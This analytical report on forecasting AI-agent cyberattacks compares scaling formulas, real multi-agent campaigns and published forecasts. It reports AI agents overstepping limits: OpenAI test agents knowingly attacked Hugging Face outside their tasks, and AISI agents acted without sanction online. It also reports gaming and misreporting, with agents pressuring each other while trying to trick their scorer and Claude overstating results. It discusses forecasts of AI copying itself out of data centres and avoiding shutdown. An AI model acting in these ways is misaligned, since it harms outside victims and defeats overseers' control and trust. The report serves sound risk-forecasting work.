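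The rule also assumes that each defender works alone. When the makers of a widely used program find and fix a flaw, one search protects everyone who installs the update. If 10,000 organisations use the program, each needs to pay only a ten-thousandth of the cost. Withers, too, counts the wide availability of such tools as an advantage for defenders. His argument about cost is stronger for what organisations don't share, such as their own software, settings and forgotten machines.

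Lohn's model and Withers's argument are compatible if a target has several routes of different strength. Averaging q over the layers of a single route is cautious, because the attacker has to pass all of them. But averaging across routes greatly understates the risk, because the attacker can pick the weakest. Suppose a company protects nearly everything with ten layers but has one old server behind only three, with q at 0.43 throughout. An attempt through the server succeeds 8% of the time, compared with 0.02% elsewhere. Thirty attempts through the server have a 92% chance of a breach, compared with less than 1% for thirty attempts elsewhere. Against a well-defended target, a large number of cheap agents may therefore be most useful for finding weakly defended routes.

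Some organisations are as poorly defended throughout as that old server. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge" organisations that have spent very little on security because they assumed nobody had much reason to attack them. Cheaper attacks undermine that assumption. An extortion gang can look for such organisations, so a forecast of how many it breaks into depends mostly on how many targets have only two or three layers of defence. Lohn's formula applies best to spy agencies, which can't choose their targets so freely.

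### The near term and the long term

According to the National Academies consultation, AI will probably favour attackers in the near term because their work is easier to speed up than defenders'. In Lohn's terms, τ falls while λ rises more slowly, and small differences in speed then have large effects. The consultation also describes a possible longer-term advantage for defenders, whose AI could continuously search for flaws, repair them and look for intruders. Defenders can also see inside their own networks, which attackers would find hard to match. The consultation gives no date for this change and contains no formal findings or recommendations.

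Experts surveyed for *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also expected AI to keep favouring attackers, with the gap gradually narrowing. Potter and colleagues found that defenders were making little use of AI, especially for repairing flaws and deploying the fixes. Lohn's model of learning attackers assumes that these steps happen, so until they speed up, forecasts based on his formulas will tend to underestimate the chance of a breach.

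## What do real attacks with many agents show?

Lohn's formulas take the number of attempts as given. Real attacks give some idea of how many attempts a group of agents makes and what those attempts achieve. Investigators have published figures on at least five attacks in which several agents worked at once. Nobody repeated any of these attacks with fewer agents or a different model, so comparing them can only suggest what extra agents add.

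In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its models to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports "a handful" of confirmed break-ins. In July 2026, the Israeli security company Dream recovered the working files of a framework that had attacked a government in Asia with up to eight agents at a time. One of Dream's executives gives the main figures in TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* adds that the agents mapped 21 connected government systems.

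Two more cases came to light in October 2026. Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI found an attacker had used an open-source tool called CyberStrikeAI to divide work among 44 agents. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched one Chinese-speaking operator's agents attack more than 1,200 websites, mostly online stores, and break into over 100 companies. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* carries the Reuters report on this campaign.

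The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Many of the agents found an unintended way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face first described the attack in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, gives the fullest count of the agents.

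| | Espionage campaign | Attack on a government | CyberStrikeAI | Online stores | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 | From 25 September 2026 | July 2026 |
| Agents | Not published | Up to 8 at once | 44 in all | Not published | About 700 |
| Targets | About 30 organisations | 21 connected systems mapped | At least 19 organisations | Over 1,200 sites | 1 company |
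| Breaches | "A handful" | 85 staff accounts | Some, number not published | Over 100 companies | 1 company |
| Time | Hours for each stage | About 4 days | "A short period" | About 23 hours per breach | About 3 days |
| Token cost | Not published | Not published | Not published | About $5,000 | Not published |
| Human role | Chose targets, approved key steps | Expert behind the framework | Not published | Brief instructions | None in the attack |
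| Who reports it | Anthropic | Dream | TrendAI | NorForge and Reuters | METR, Redwood Research and Hugging Face |

Most of these figures are vendors' claims. Anthropic sells the model used in the case it reported, while Dream and TrendAI sell protection against such attacks. NorForge's account has better support because Reuters reviewed the operator's records and independently identified victims. Wijk and his colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they depended on it for data, accepted free use of its models and let it redact parts of their report. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

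### Yield per target

Only the attack on online stores has enough published figures to calculate a success rate and a cost per breach. About 100 breaches from 1,200 sites is a success rate of 8%. The total cost was $5,000, or about $4.20 per site and $50 per breach. The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches*, which relays further details from NorForge, gives similar figures of around 10% and $5 per task. It also reports that the operator's dashboards held over 1,100 attack projects, roughly one per site, so the operator seems to have moved on after a failure instead of starting again on the same site.

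These figures are rough, partly because attackers can break into a site connected to a company without getting into the company's main network. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, told Reuters that the attackers had reached only a standalone site with product support information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a site run by one of its suppliers. Such sites may be much easier to break into than a main network. Reuters also couldn't establish how much data the attackers took.

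The number of breaches is also uncertain. SharkNinja, the farm equipment maker Deere and two smaller businesses acknowledged an incident, but most of the other evidence comes from the agents' own records. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results in the espionage campaign and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. If only half of the breaches on the operator's dashboards were real, the average cost would have been $100 per breach. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $5,000 total is Fagerland's estimate rather than a billed amount.

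The token budget per site is very uncertain. At the rates AISI paid, the cost per site of $4.20 would buy about 5 million tokens with Anthropic's Opus models or about 350 million with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fagerland thinks the operator probably used a DeepSeek model inside Claude Code, which would make the higher number more likely, but he hasn't confirmed it.

Other attackers may pay little or nothing for their tokens. According to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, a summary of a Google threat report, criminals steal access to AI accounts and advertise it for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. TrendAI investigated an attacker who tried to hijack other people's AI computing. An estimate of the number of agents based on an attacker's money could therefore be far too low.

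If the "handful" of break-ins in the espionage campaign means three to six among 30 targets, the success rate was 10% to 20%. This is hard to compare with the 8% for online stores, even though the rates look close, because the espionage targets included major technology companies and government agencies, and human operators directed the agents. For CyberStrikeAI, TrendAI confirmed serious breaches at only some of the 19 or more organisations and found no evidence of success at many of the others.

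Published yields are probably higher than the average for all such campaigns, since a campaign that fails everywhere leaves no victims to report it. AISI provided a rare count of failures after its own agents misbehaved during a test in July 2026. It found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 evaluation attempts (incident report, quoted in Willison, 2026). None did any known harm, and AISI describes the attempts against real people and organisations as unsuccessful. But even 19 independent failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 15%, so they don't show that these agents were worse at breaking in than the ones that attacked the stores.

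### More targets or harder ones?

Running many agents clearly let the attacker of the online stores reach more targets. Successful intrusions took about 23 hours. If failures took as long, as TechRadar reports, one agent would have needed more than three years to work through all 1,200 sites, breaking into one about every twelve days. The operator finished in less than a month, so they must have been attacking an average of around 40 or more sites at once.

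The campaign's $5,000 cost comes to about 18 cents per site per hour over those 23-hour attempts. An Opus 5.5 agent writing continuously at standard speed costs $3.60 per hour. The agents must therefore have used a much cheaper model, spent most of their time waiting, or both. If they were mostly waiting, faster inference would have added little.

Some of the intrusions impressed Fagerland. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for connected systems and reported breaking into one after hours of trial and error. This is some evidence of depth, but that depth seems to have come from persistence on one target, which depends more on the model and the token budget than on the number of other sites under attack.

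CyberStrikeAI also seems to have helped attackers pursue more targets. According to Mynavi News, TrendAI found that the weaknesses attackers use have changed little, and that its cases involved old exposed systems and default passwords. But attackers have become better able to investigate many targets in parallel, keep going and work in the victims' language. Nicholas Butts, a Microsoft policy director, told NDTV much the same about attackers in general, and said that AI was still not better at hacking than the best people.

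The attack on the government went deeper into a single network of organisations. At most eight agents compromised 85 employee accounts in four days and used 84 of them to get further into connected systems. They also took at least 2,564 personnel records, according to Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter that relays Dream's findings. But Dream's executive says only the attack's scale was especially impressive or novel, not its fundamentals. In TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan*, an expert at another security company says the agents "invented nothing new". The agents therefore seem to have reached more of a single target without having to overcome unusually strong defences.

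The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that agents can reach a harder target by working together. The agents got into several of the company's internal clusters (groups of servers) and obtained some internal datasets and credentials. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent found a first way in early on 11 July. After another agent reproduced it, hundreds dropped other work to join the attack, and by that afternoon a third had gained control of servers. If the agents had been unable to communicate, each would have had to find the first way in for itself.

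The group therefore resembled Lohn's attackers that keep their progress. Hugging Face closed the original flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, so the agents all lost access at the same time.

Even so, breaking into such a company may not take 700 agents. Individual agents made the key discoveries, and nobody knows whether ten would have been enough. The main model was also an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, whereas the agents that attacked the online stores probably ran on a cheap one. The attack with the most agents on a single target may therefore also have had the most capable model, so a forecaster can't attribute how far it got to the number of agents alone.

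### Did sharing work help?

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a larger effort by the agents to trick the program that scored their test. Some of their experiments produced a result only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so a lone agent could not have learned from them. In the group, agents with little budget left sometimes volunteered to submit and stop, or gave in to pressure from others to do so, and left the results for the agents still running.

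Wijk and his colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar capability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. That is an advantage over separate attempts, though they didn't test it experimentally. By 13 July, the agents still hadn't found a general way to trick the scorer. The investigators couldn't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

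The agents also organised themselves to some extent. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it. The agents agreed on signals for stopping or vetoing each other's actions on shared equipment, but they still had conflicts. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each.

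Most of the 700 agents may have done little against Hugging Face itself. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of the actions that Hugging Face reconstructed. They total about 12,700 for 11–13 July, an average of only 18 per agent. Unless many actions went unrecorded, a few agents probably took most of the actions, or most agents took part only briefly.

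The agents also tended to make the same choice. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. This focused their effort on a promising target but left few agents to explore other ideas, much as debate made agents more alike in the laboratory. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators. The loss of the coordinators may not be the main reason for the fall, because the agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer.

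Agents shared work in the other cases too. Those that attacked the online stores posted their findings on a project board, according to the Ritz Herald. In the attack on the government, each agent had its own target or technique. Exploring ChatGPT describes one agent checking another's findings, which is useful when agents overstate their results. But no one has published the results of similar agents working alone against the same targets, so we don't know how much sharing helped in these attacks.

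### How much did people still decide?

People made the main decisions in the espionage campaign. They chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords and the final list of data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes.

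These times imply a limit on how many operations one person can supervise. If a person spends one minute on an operation for every 18 to 30 minutes its agents work, they can keep roughly 20 to 30 operations going without making any of them wait. If people instead did 10–20% of the work, and this took the same share of the time, the limit would be only 5 to 10. Beyond the limit, the attacker has to hire more people or stop approving each step. Otherwise, extra agents would mostly wait for a decision.

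The operator who attacked the online stores avoided this limit by giving the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and then letting them work unsupervised. That makes sense when a failed attempt costs $4 and hundreds of other targets remain. A spy agency that could lose its only chance through a careless action has more reason to keep a person involved, even if that slows the agents down.

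The operator's instructions were short, but they relied on expertise built into Cairn, an open-source program that someone else had written for coordinating agents. Dream's executive similarly says "a real expert" was behind the attack on the government, and that the expert's knowledge was part of the system. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a security company's study of material that attackers left behind, found that an attacker's existing skill had a large effect on what they could achieve with AI. Novices had limited success, while advanced users built much more sophisticated tools. A good scaffold may let many operators benefit from an expert's skill, but none of these cases measures how much of that skill carries over.

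A single autonomous agent can also choose what to try next. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, describes an operator whose agent responded to a failed attack by searching for other known flaws and switching to more valuable ones. Even so, the campaign had "limited impacts".

Human decisions played the smallest part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks inside a test, but the agents themselves chose Hugging Face as a target. They recognised that attacking it was outside their tasks and did so anyway. A forecast that counts only operations people decide to launch would miss attacks like this one.

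### How many agents were there?

A victim may be unable to tell from the actions it sees on its own systems how many agents are attacking it. Hugging Face's first disclosure described an "autonomous AI agent system" but gave no number of agents. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, refers to the attacker as "the agent". Investigators could count the 1,200 agents on the message board and the 700 in the attack only by using OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the whole test.

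The smaller cases have similar problems. CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents had different jobs, and the published accounts don't give the number that ran at once. Dream found agents labelled A to Q, which would be 17 if every letter was used, but no more than eight ran at once. In The Straits Times' *Security firm finds China-linked AI agent behind Japan cyberattacks*, investigators link an AI tool called Artex to attacks on Japanese companies and count six attacking machines, but each machine could have run one agent or hundreds.

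The espionage campaign's rate of activity allows a rough guess at how many agents ran at once. Anthropic reports several operations per second at the peak. If each agent performed one operation every five seconds, three operations per second would require about 15 agents. The number would be lower if each agent could start several operations together, and higher if agents spent longer thinking between operations.

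A forecast can depend heavily on how many agents are counted. Treating the Hugging Face attack as the work of one agent would greatly overestimate what a single copy of the model can do in three days. Dividing the result by tens of thousands would underestimate it, because most of those agents never joined the message board. The 700 participants are a better value for N, but probably still too high if many of them joined only briefly.

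## How have published forecasts combined the three quantities?

Four published forecasts avoid counting agents by predicting what an AI system achieves as a whole. Each predicts a different quantity: the number of human hackers an AI could replace, the yearly harm from attacks, the score on a set of challenges, or the date when a certain kind of attacker becomes possible. All four start from a measure or proxy of model intelligence. None has a separate input for inference speed or the number of agents, so these affect the forecasts only through assumptions.

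### Counting in human hackers

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate most of their own research by the end of 2027. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicts how well the best AI inside the leading American company will hack. The main measure is the hacking horizon, which is the length of the hacking tasks that the AI can complete 50% of, measured by how long they would take a team of five top professionals. A horizon of five hours therefore corresponds to tasks that take 25 person-hours of expert work.

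The AI has to work at cost parity, meaning it can't use more computing than the team's wages would buy. Five people who each spend 400 hours on a task at $100 an hour cost $200,000. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, that would pay for 20,000 runs and up to a trillion tokens. The AI's owner could spend the money on one long attempt, many copies or faster inference, and the horizon would be the same if the task got done. The measure thus combines intelligence, speed and number of agents under a single budget, but a forecaster can't tell from it what ten times as many agents would achieve.

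Dean converts the horizon into "top-hacker-equivalents", the size of the expert team whose work over a given time the AI could do more cheaply or quickly:

top-hacker-equivalents = 5 × hacking horizon ÷ time allowed

A 400-hour horizon is 2,000 person-hours, so the AI could do the work of 250 hackers for an 8-hour day or 10 hackers for 200 hours, about a month of work. The table gives the predictions for the American company.

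| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Hackers replaced for 8 hours | Under 1 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Hackers replaced for 200 hours | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Speed of AI research compared with no AI help | 1.05 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 5 times | 25 times | 1,000 times |

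Some entries don't follow the formula. For the leading Chinese company in April 2027, the formula converts a 10-hour horizon into about 6 hackers replaced for a day, but Dean lists 15.

A bigger problem is that the two measures use different success rates. The horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds 50% of the time, whereas a top-hacker-equivalent requires the AI to complete 95% of the team's tasks, and the formula doesn't adjust for the difference. On the S-shaped curve used for time horizons, with the steepness k set to 1, the 95% horizon is a nineteenth of the 50% horizon, so the 400 hours become 21 and the 250 hackers become 13. The reduction could be larger, because METR put GPT-5.2's horizon on software tasks at 6 hours 34 minutes for 50% success but only 55 minutes for 80%, which implies a k of about 0.7. With that value, the AI would replace about 4 hackers for a day.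 Dean's figures make more sense as the size of team whose work the AI could do half the time.

The formula also treats five people working for 400 hours as equal to 250 people working for eight hours. Dean expects weaker hackers and less time for sequential work to hurt larger teams, and specialists and parallel work to help them. He is unsure how to model either effect, so he assumes they cancel out.

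A large team with only a day may not come close to matching a small team with far more time. Suppose that 5% of a job has to happen in sequence and any number of people can share the rest. If five people take 400 hours, 250 people take about 90, and no team can finish in less than 83. An AI that could do this job would be worth more than any number of hackers with only a day. If the job instead needed many kinds of expertise, 250 specialists might outdo five generalists with far more time, and the AI would replace fewer hackers. Attackers who run many copies of an AI also need to know how well their work divides, and the formula doesn't help them determine that.

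### Hacking skill and research speed

Up to the end of 2026, Dean's horizons come from Cybench. Dean fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and extends it to 100%. The fastest human team took 25 hours to solve the hardest Cybench challenge, and Dean divides this by five to get a horizon of 5 hours, because competition puzzles are easier than real hacking. Some discount is reasonable, but Dean's reason for dividing by five is odd. Dean supposes that a team facing a real target has to try about five approaches before one works. The real task would then take five times as long as the matching puzzle, so an AI that solved the puzzle and could also search through approaches would have a horizon of 125 hours.

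Once Cybench reaches 100%, it can't measure further progress. From then on, Dean assumes that hacking skill rises with the speed of AI research, which he expects AI to multiply by 1,000 by December 2027. As a result, the horizon grows faster over time, doubling about every 4.6 months during 2026, every month between April and August 2027, and every two weeks after that. If the 2026 rate continued for another year, the horizon in December 2027 would be 30 hours, enough to replace 19 hackers for a day instead of the 100,000 in his forecast.

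The most dramatic predictions therefore depend on AI research speeding up this much and on hacking ability keeping pace. Evidence about hacking in 2025 and 2026 does not test either condition, so a forecaster could accept Dean's numbers for 2026 and still reject those for late 2027.

### The forecast's record

Dean predicted a Cybench score of 80% for December 2025, and Irregular gives 82% as the best score that November. But Dean's forecast was for a company's best internal model, with up to ten attempts per challenge and feedback on each. The measured scores are for public models, and some companies tested only a subset of the challenges. Ten attempts would probably have raised the measured scores, so the forecast was, if anything, slightly too cautious.

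The prediction for December 2026 is 100%, which looks likely to come true on time. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.5 already solved an average of 94.1% of challenges in single attempts, so ten attempts with feedback might well bring it to 100% or close.

The horizons are harder to judge. AISI measured a 50% horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes for the best models of 2025, against one expert. Dean's horizon of 50 minutes for a team of five is 4.2 person-hours, about three times as much. However, at AISI's average cost per run, the wages for those 4.2 hours would buy about 2 billion tokens, about 800 times AISI's usual limit.

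For 2026, AISI estimates an 80% horizon of 14 hours with 50 million tokens. If k is 1, that is 56 hours at 50% success, more than twice the 25 person-hours that Dean predicts for December. But AISI's tasks are also mostly puzzles, and Dean's fivefold discount would reduce the 56 hours to 11, less than half of the prediction. Whether the forecast looks too low or too high therefore depends on whether the discount is applied. Growth rates are easier to compare because the discount cancels out. Dean's horizon grows sixfold in 2026, almost exactly the rate that AISI estimated in February.

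### From benchmark scores to yearly harm

Dean's forecast is about what an AI can do, not how often anyone will use it to attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, address the second question with models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

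expected harm per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

If 50 gangs each make 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success does $200,000 of harm, the expected harm is $10 million a year. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the model finds the chance of success by multiplying together the chance of each step given that the previous one worked. This is like Lohn's q^m, but with a different q for each step.

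Murray and colleagues join the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, with a probability distribution for each quantity. A benchmark score at the top of the network determines the distributions of the other factors. The score comes from either Cybench or BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure. Researchers first estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change as AI solved harder benchmark tasks, and a computer draws many random values from their answers to produce a distribution of total harm.

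No one has measured how benchmark scores affect the factors, so the results depend heavily on who provides the estimates. Nine human experts provided them for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. This required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used a language model playing five experts. In the ransomware scenario, which was also given to the model, the humans expected much larger increases in harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The model's probabilities were similar to the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

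AI from late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two, including espionage by leading states. The reduction is probably not real. The language model's estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools would hinder expert hackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those of the original estimates, and this lowered the average by leaving out rare but very harmful cases.

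### Where intelligence, speed and number would enter

A better model could raise all four of Murray and colleagues' factors. It lets less skilled people attack, improves the chance of success at each step and may help attackers do more damage afterwards. Extra agents would mainly raise the number of attacks per attacker. Faster inference would let an attacker finish more attacks in a year and would raise the chance of success where defenders are racing to respond.

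In the example with $10 million of harm, suppose that an attack has ten steps that each succeed 74% of the time. A better model that raised the rate to 80% would roughly double the harm, and so would twice as many agents making twice as many attacks. The two changes are equivalent for gangs with plenty of targets, but not for a spy agency with only one, because each further attempt on the same target adds less to the chance of success.

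The published models don't make these separate adjustments, because their only input is the hardest benchmark task that an AI can complete in a single attempt. They give the same forecast for an attacker with ten agents as for one with a thousand, unless the experts happened to have a particular number in mind. An AI that solves a challenge in 2% of its attempts may count as unable to solve it, even if the attacker could easily run it fifty times.

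Murray and colleagues also calculate how much each factor contributes to the increase in harm. They compare logarithms because the factors are multiplied together. If AI doubles the number of attackers, raises attacks per attacker by half and triples the chance of success, harm rises ninefold. The chance of success then accounts for 50% of the increase (ln 3 ÷ ln 9), the number of attackers for 32% and attacks per attacker for 18%.

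The number of attacks per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of the nine scenarios. The language model's reasons included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure. The campaign against online stores casts some doubt on this, at least for simple attacks, because few people could attack over 1,200 sites by hand in under a month. One campaign can't establish a typical number, but this one shows that the number of attacks per attacker can grow very quickly.

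Murray and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as a forecast of real harm. They leave out new defences because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They took Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench as the state of the art in October 2025, but GPT-5.5 has since come close to the maximum. Their models therefore can't represent further progress in factors that depend on Cybench. BountyBench was much harder, though, with a best score of 12.5% in October 2025.

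### Forecasting the score itself

The risk models need a benchmark score as input, so a forecast of future harm requires a forecast of future scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to make one. Each starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. Two of the methods go straight from there to the benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then use the curve to convert that measure into a score:

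ability = c × date + d

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(g × ability + f))

where c, d, g and f are constants fitted to past models. One measure of ability is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises how models differ across many benchmarks.

To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They then predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the older groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) for the best models of each period across six benchmarks of general ability.

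| Intermediate measure | Starting from training computing | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with PC-1 did best, but Pimpale and colleagues used release date with Elo for their forecasts because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack the scores that PC-1 requires. They ran 17 models on Cybench with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2 million tokens. They predicted Cybench scores for January 2026 of 55% with that scaffold and 66% with the best available ones.

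The best score had already reached 82% two months earlier, so even the higher prediction was at least 16 points too low. That error is well above the method's typical 9.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues also expected the best scaffolds to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to April 2029. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% before December 2026.

The test was too easy to reveal the problem. Some of its predictions were for only two months ahead, whereas the Cybench forecast was for nearly a year ahead, and none of the six test benchmarks involved agents. The forecast also left out the growing use of tokens at run time, which Pimpale and colleagues said might make it too conservative. On AISI's challenges, each doubling of the token budget adds a little over 5 points, so an eightfold increase could explain a gap of 16 points. The effect on Cybench may be different,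 and better training surely contributed too.

The scaffold may also explain part of the forecast error. On a set of software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The gap was much smaller on Cybench, which Pimpale and colleagues attributed to developers' lack of effort. A forecaster who assumes the gap will stay small will miss the gains that come when developers put in more effort.

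### Forecasting a kind of attacker

In 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated when AI agents will be able to run whole cyber campaigns without human help. IAPS set its threshold at the third of RAND's five levels of cyber operations, which range from operations by amateurs with $1,000 and a few days to those by leading states with 1,000 people and $1 billion. A third-level operation is one by about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million. The agents must be able to break into well-defended networks and keep themselves running, for example by obtaining computing power and avoiding shutdown.

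To get a date, IAPS replaces this definition with a time horizon of one working month, or 192 hours, at 50% success. Its calculation is

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(192 ÷ current horizon in hours)

IAPS uses METR's software tasks as a proxy for an agent's ability to keep running, and AISI's cyber tasks as a proxy for its ability to attack. A time horizon of 192 hours is 4.9 doublings from the 6.6 hours GPT-5.2 reached on METR's tasks in December 2025, and 7.2 doublings from the 1 hour 20 minutes AISI reported for its tasks in mid-2025. IAPS concludes that agents with both abilities could become feasible between 2028 and 2030, but calls this a suggestive sketch and not a precise forecast.

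The result depends mainly on the doubling time. IAPS used 7 and 8 months, while the more recent estimates are 4.2 and 4.7 months. The next table repeats the calculation with the newer estimates and adds Dean's forecast, with the team's horizon converted to person-hours.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Date of a 192-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 7 months | Autumn 2028 |
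| METR's software tasks | 4.2 months | About September 2027 |
| AISI's cyber tasks | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| AISI's cyber tasks | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |
| Dean's forecast for December 2026 | 4.6 months, as in 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Dean's forecast for December 2026 | Shortening, as published | Spring 2027 |

Recent growth rates bring the estimates much closer together. IAPS points out that the agents need both kinds of ability, so the one that develops more slowly determines the date. Its estimate is therefore 2030 rather than a range starting in 2028, and the updated estimate is spring 2028. Even spring 2028 could be too late, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than the AISI trend implied. But some steps of an attack allow only one try, and requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add nearly three doublings, or about a year at the recent rates.

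The calculation also leaves out how well several agents could divide the campaign among themselves. Ten hackers working for three months put in 30 person-months, but the horizon is only one person-month. A single agent doing all the work would need almost five more doublings of its horizon, which would take about two more years at 4.7 months per doubling. The earlier date makes sense only if several agents can share the work.

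Hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle to running ten agents. IAPS expects an initial setup to need tens to hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips, and even one of the racks Epoch AI modelled could serve more than ten agents at once.

### Matching the forecast to the question

Dean's approach is most useful to a spy agency's rival that is worried about one well-defended target, because it tries to relate an AI's ability to its success against particular defences. Dean asked ten participants in a security forecasting session how long a horizon an AI would need to take control of its own server in a highly secure data centre. Their answers averaged about 270 days of work by a top team, which Dean rounds up to a year, or 3,000 hours. A horizon of 4,000 hours would imply a 50% chance that the AI could copy itself out of the data centre, but Dean lowers this to 10% because he expects the strongest defences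 to be in place by then. These estimates are a few people's judgements, not measurements, and they don't specify how many attempts the AI makes.

The risk models are useful to an insurer or government that wants to predict how many victims extortion gangs will have in a year. Their structure is more useful than their current numbers. An insurer could replace the experts' guesses about attacks per attacker with counts from real campaigns, and use measured costs to estimate how many agents a gang can afford.

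Pimpale and colleagues' method suits the narrower question of how well models will do on an existing benchmark within the next year or so, and it stops being useful once scores approach 100%. The IAPS approach works over longer periods. It predicts when autonomous attackers will become feasible, which helps a government decide how soon to prepare for them, but it doesn't predict how many there will be or whom they will attack.

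None of the four predicts how long an operation would take, so a forecaster has to estimate that separately.

Using each forecast as the input to the next, from release date to benchmark score to chance of success to harm, would cover more of the problem but also compound the errors. In the ten-step attack, raising the estimated success rate of each step from 74% to 79% nearly doubles the predicted number of breaches. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of a single benchmark score was off by three times that five-point difference.

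## Which scaling laws would a better forecast need?

A forecaster can already combine published formulas into one that keeps intelligence, speed and number of agents separate. The combined formula is only an illustration, because nobody has tested the parts together and several come from tasks other than hacking. Forecasters can still use it to find which missing measurements would change a forecast most.

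Suppose that N agents attack one target for a time T. Each attempt uses B tokens, which the agent processes at v tokens per second, and also takes a time w outside the model. The number of attempts they finish is

A = N × ⌊T ÷ (B ÷ v + w)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Faster inference shrinks only B ÷ v, as in Amdahl's law. If the attempts have a correlation ρ, they count as

A* = A ÷ (1 + (A − 1)ρ)

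independent attempts. Let p be the chance that one attempt with budget B succeeds when there are no defenders, and suppose that the target adds m layers of defence, each of which fails with probability q. The chance of at least one breach is then

1 − (1 − p × q^m)^(A*)

A better model raises p and q, while extra agents and faster inference raise A.

### A worked forecast

Suppose an attacker has 100 agents and a target that resembles The Last Ones, the AISI range that Mythos Preview completed in 60% of attempts with 100 million tokens. If the target also has four layers of defence, with q at 0.43 as in Lohn's example, each attempt has about a 2% chance of success. At 30 million tokens a day, an agent takes 80 hours to use 100 million tokens. Tools take another 16 hours, so an attempt lasts four days and each agent finishes one in a week.

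The table gives the chance of a breach for two assumed correlations, and then changes one other assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9.5% |
| Twice as many agents | 56% | 9.7% |
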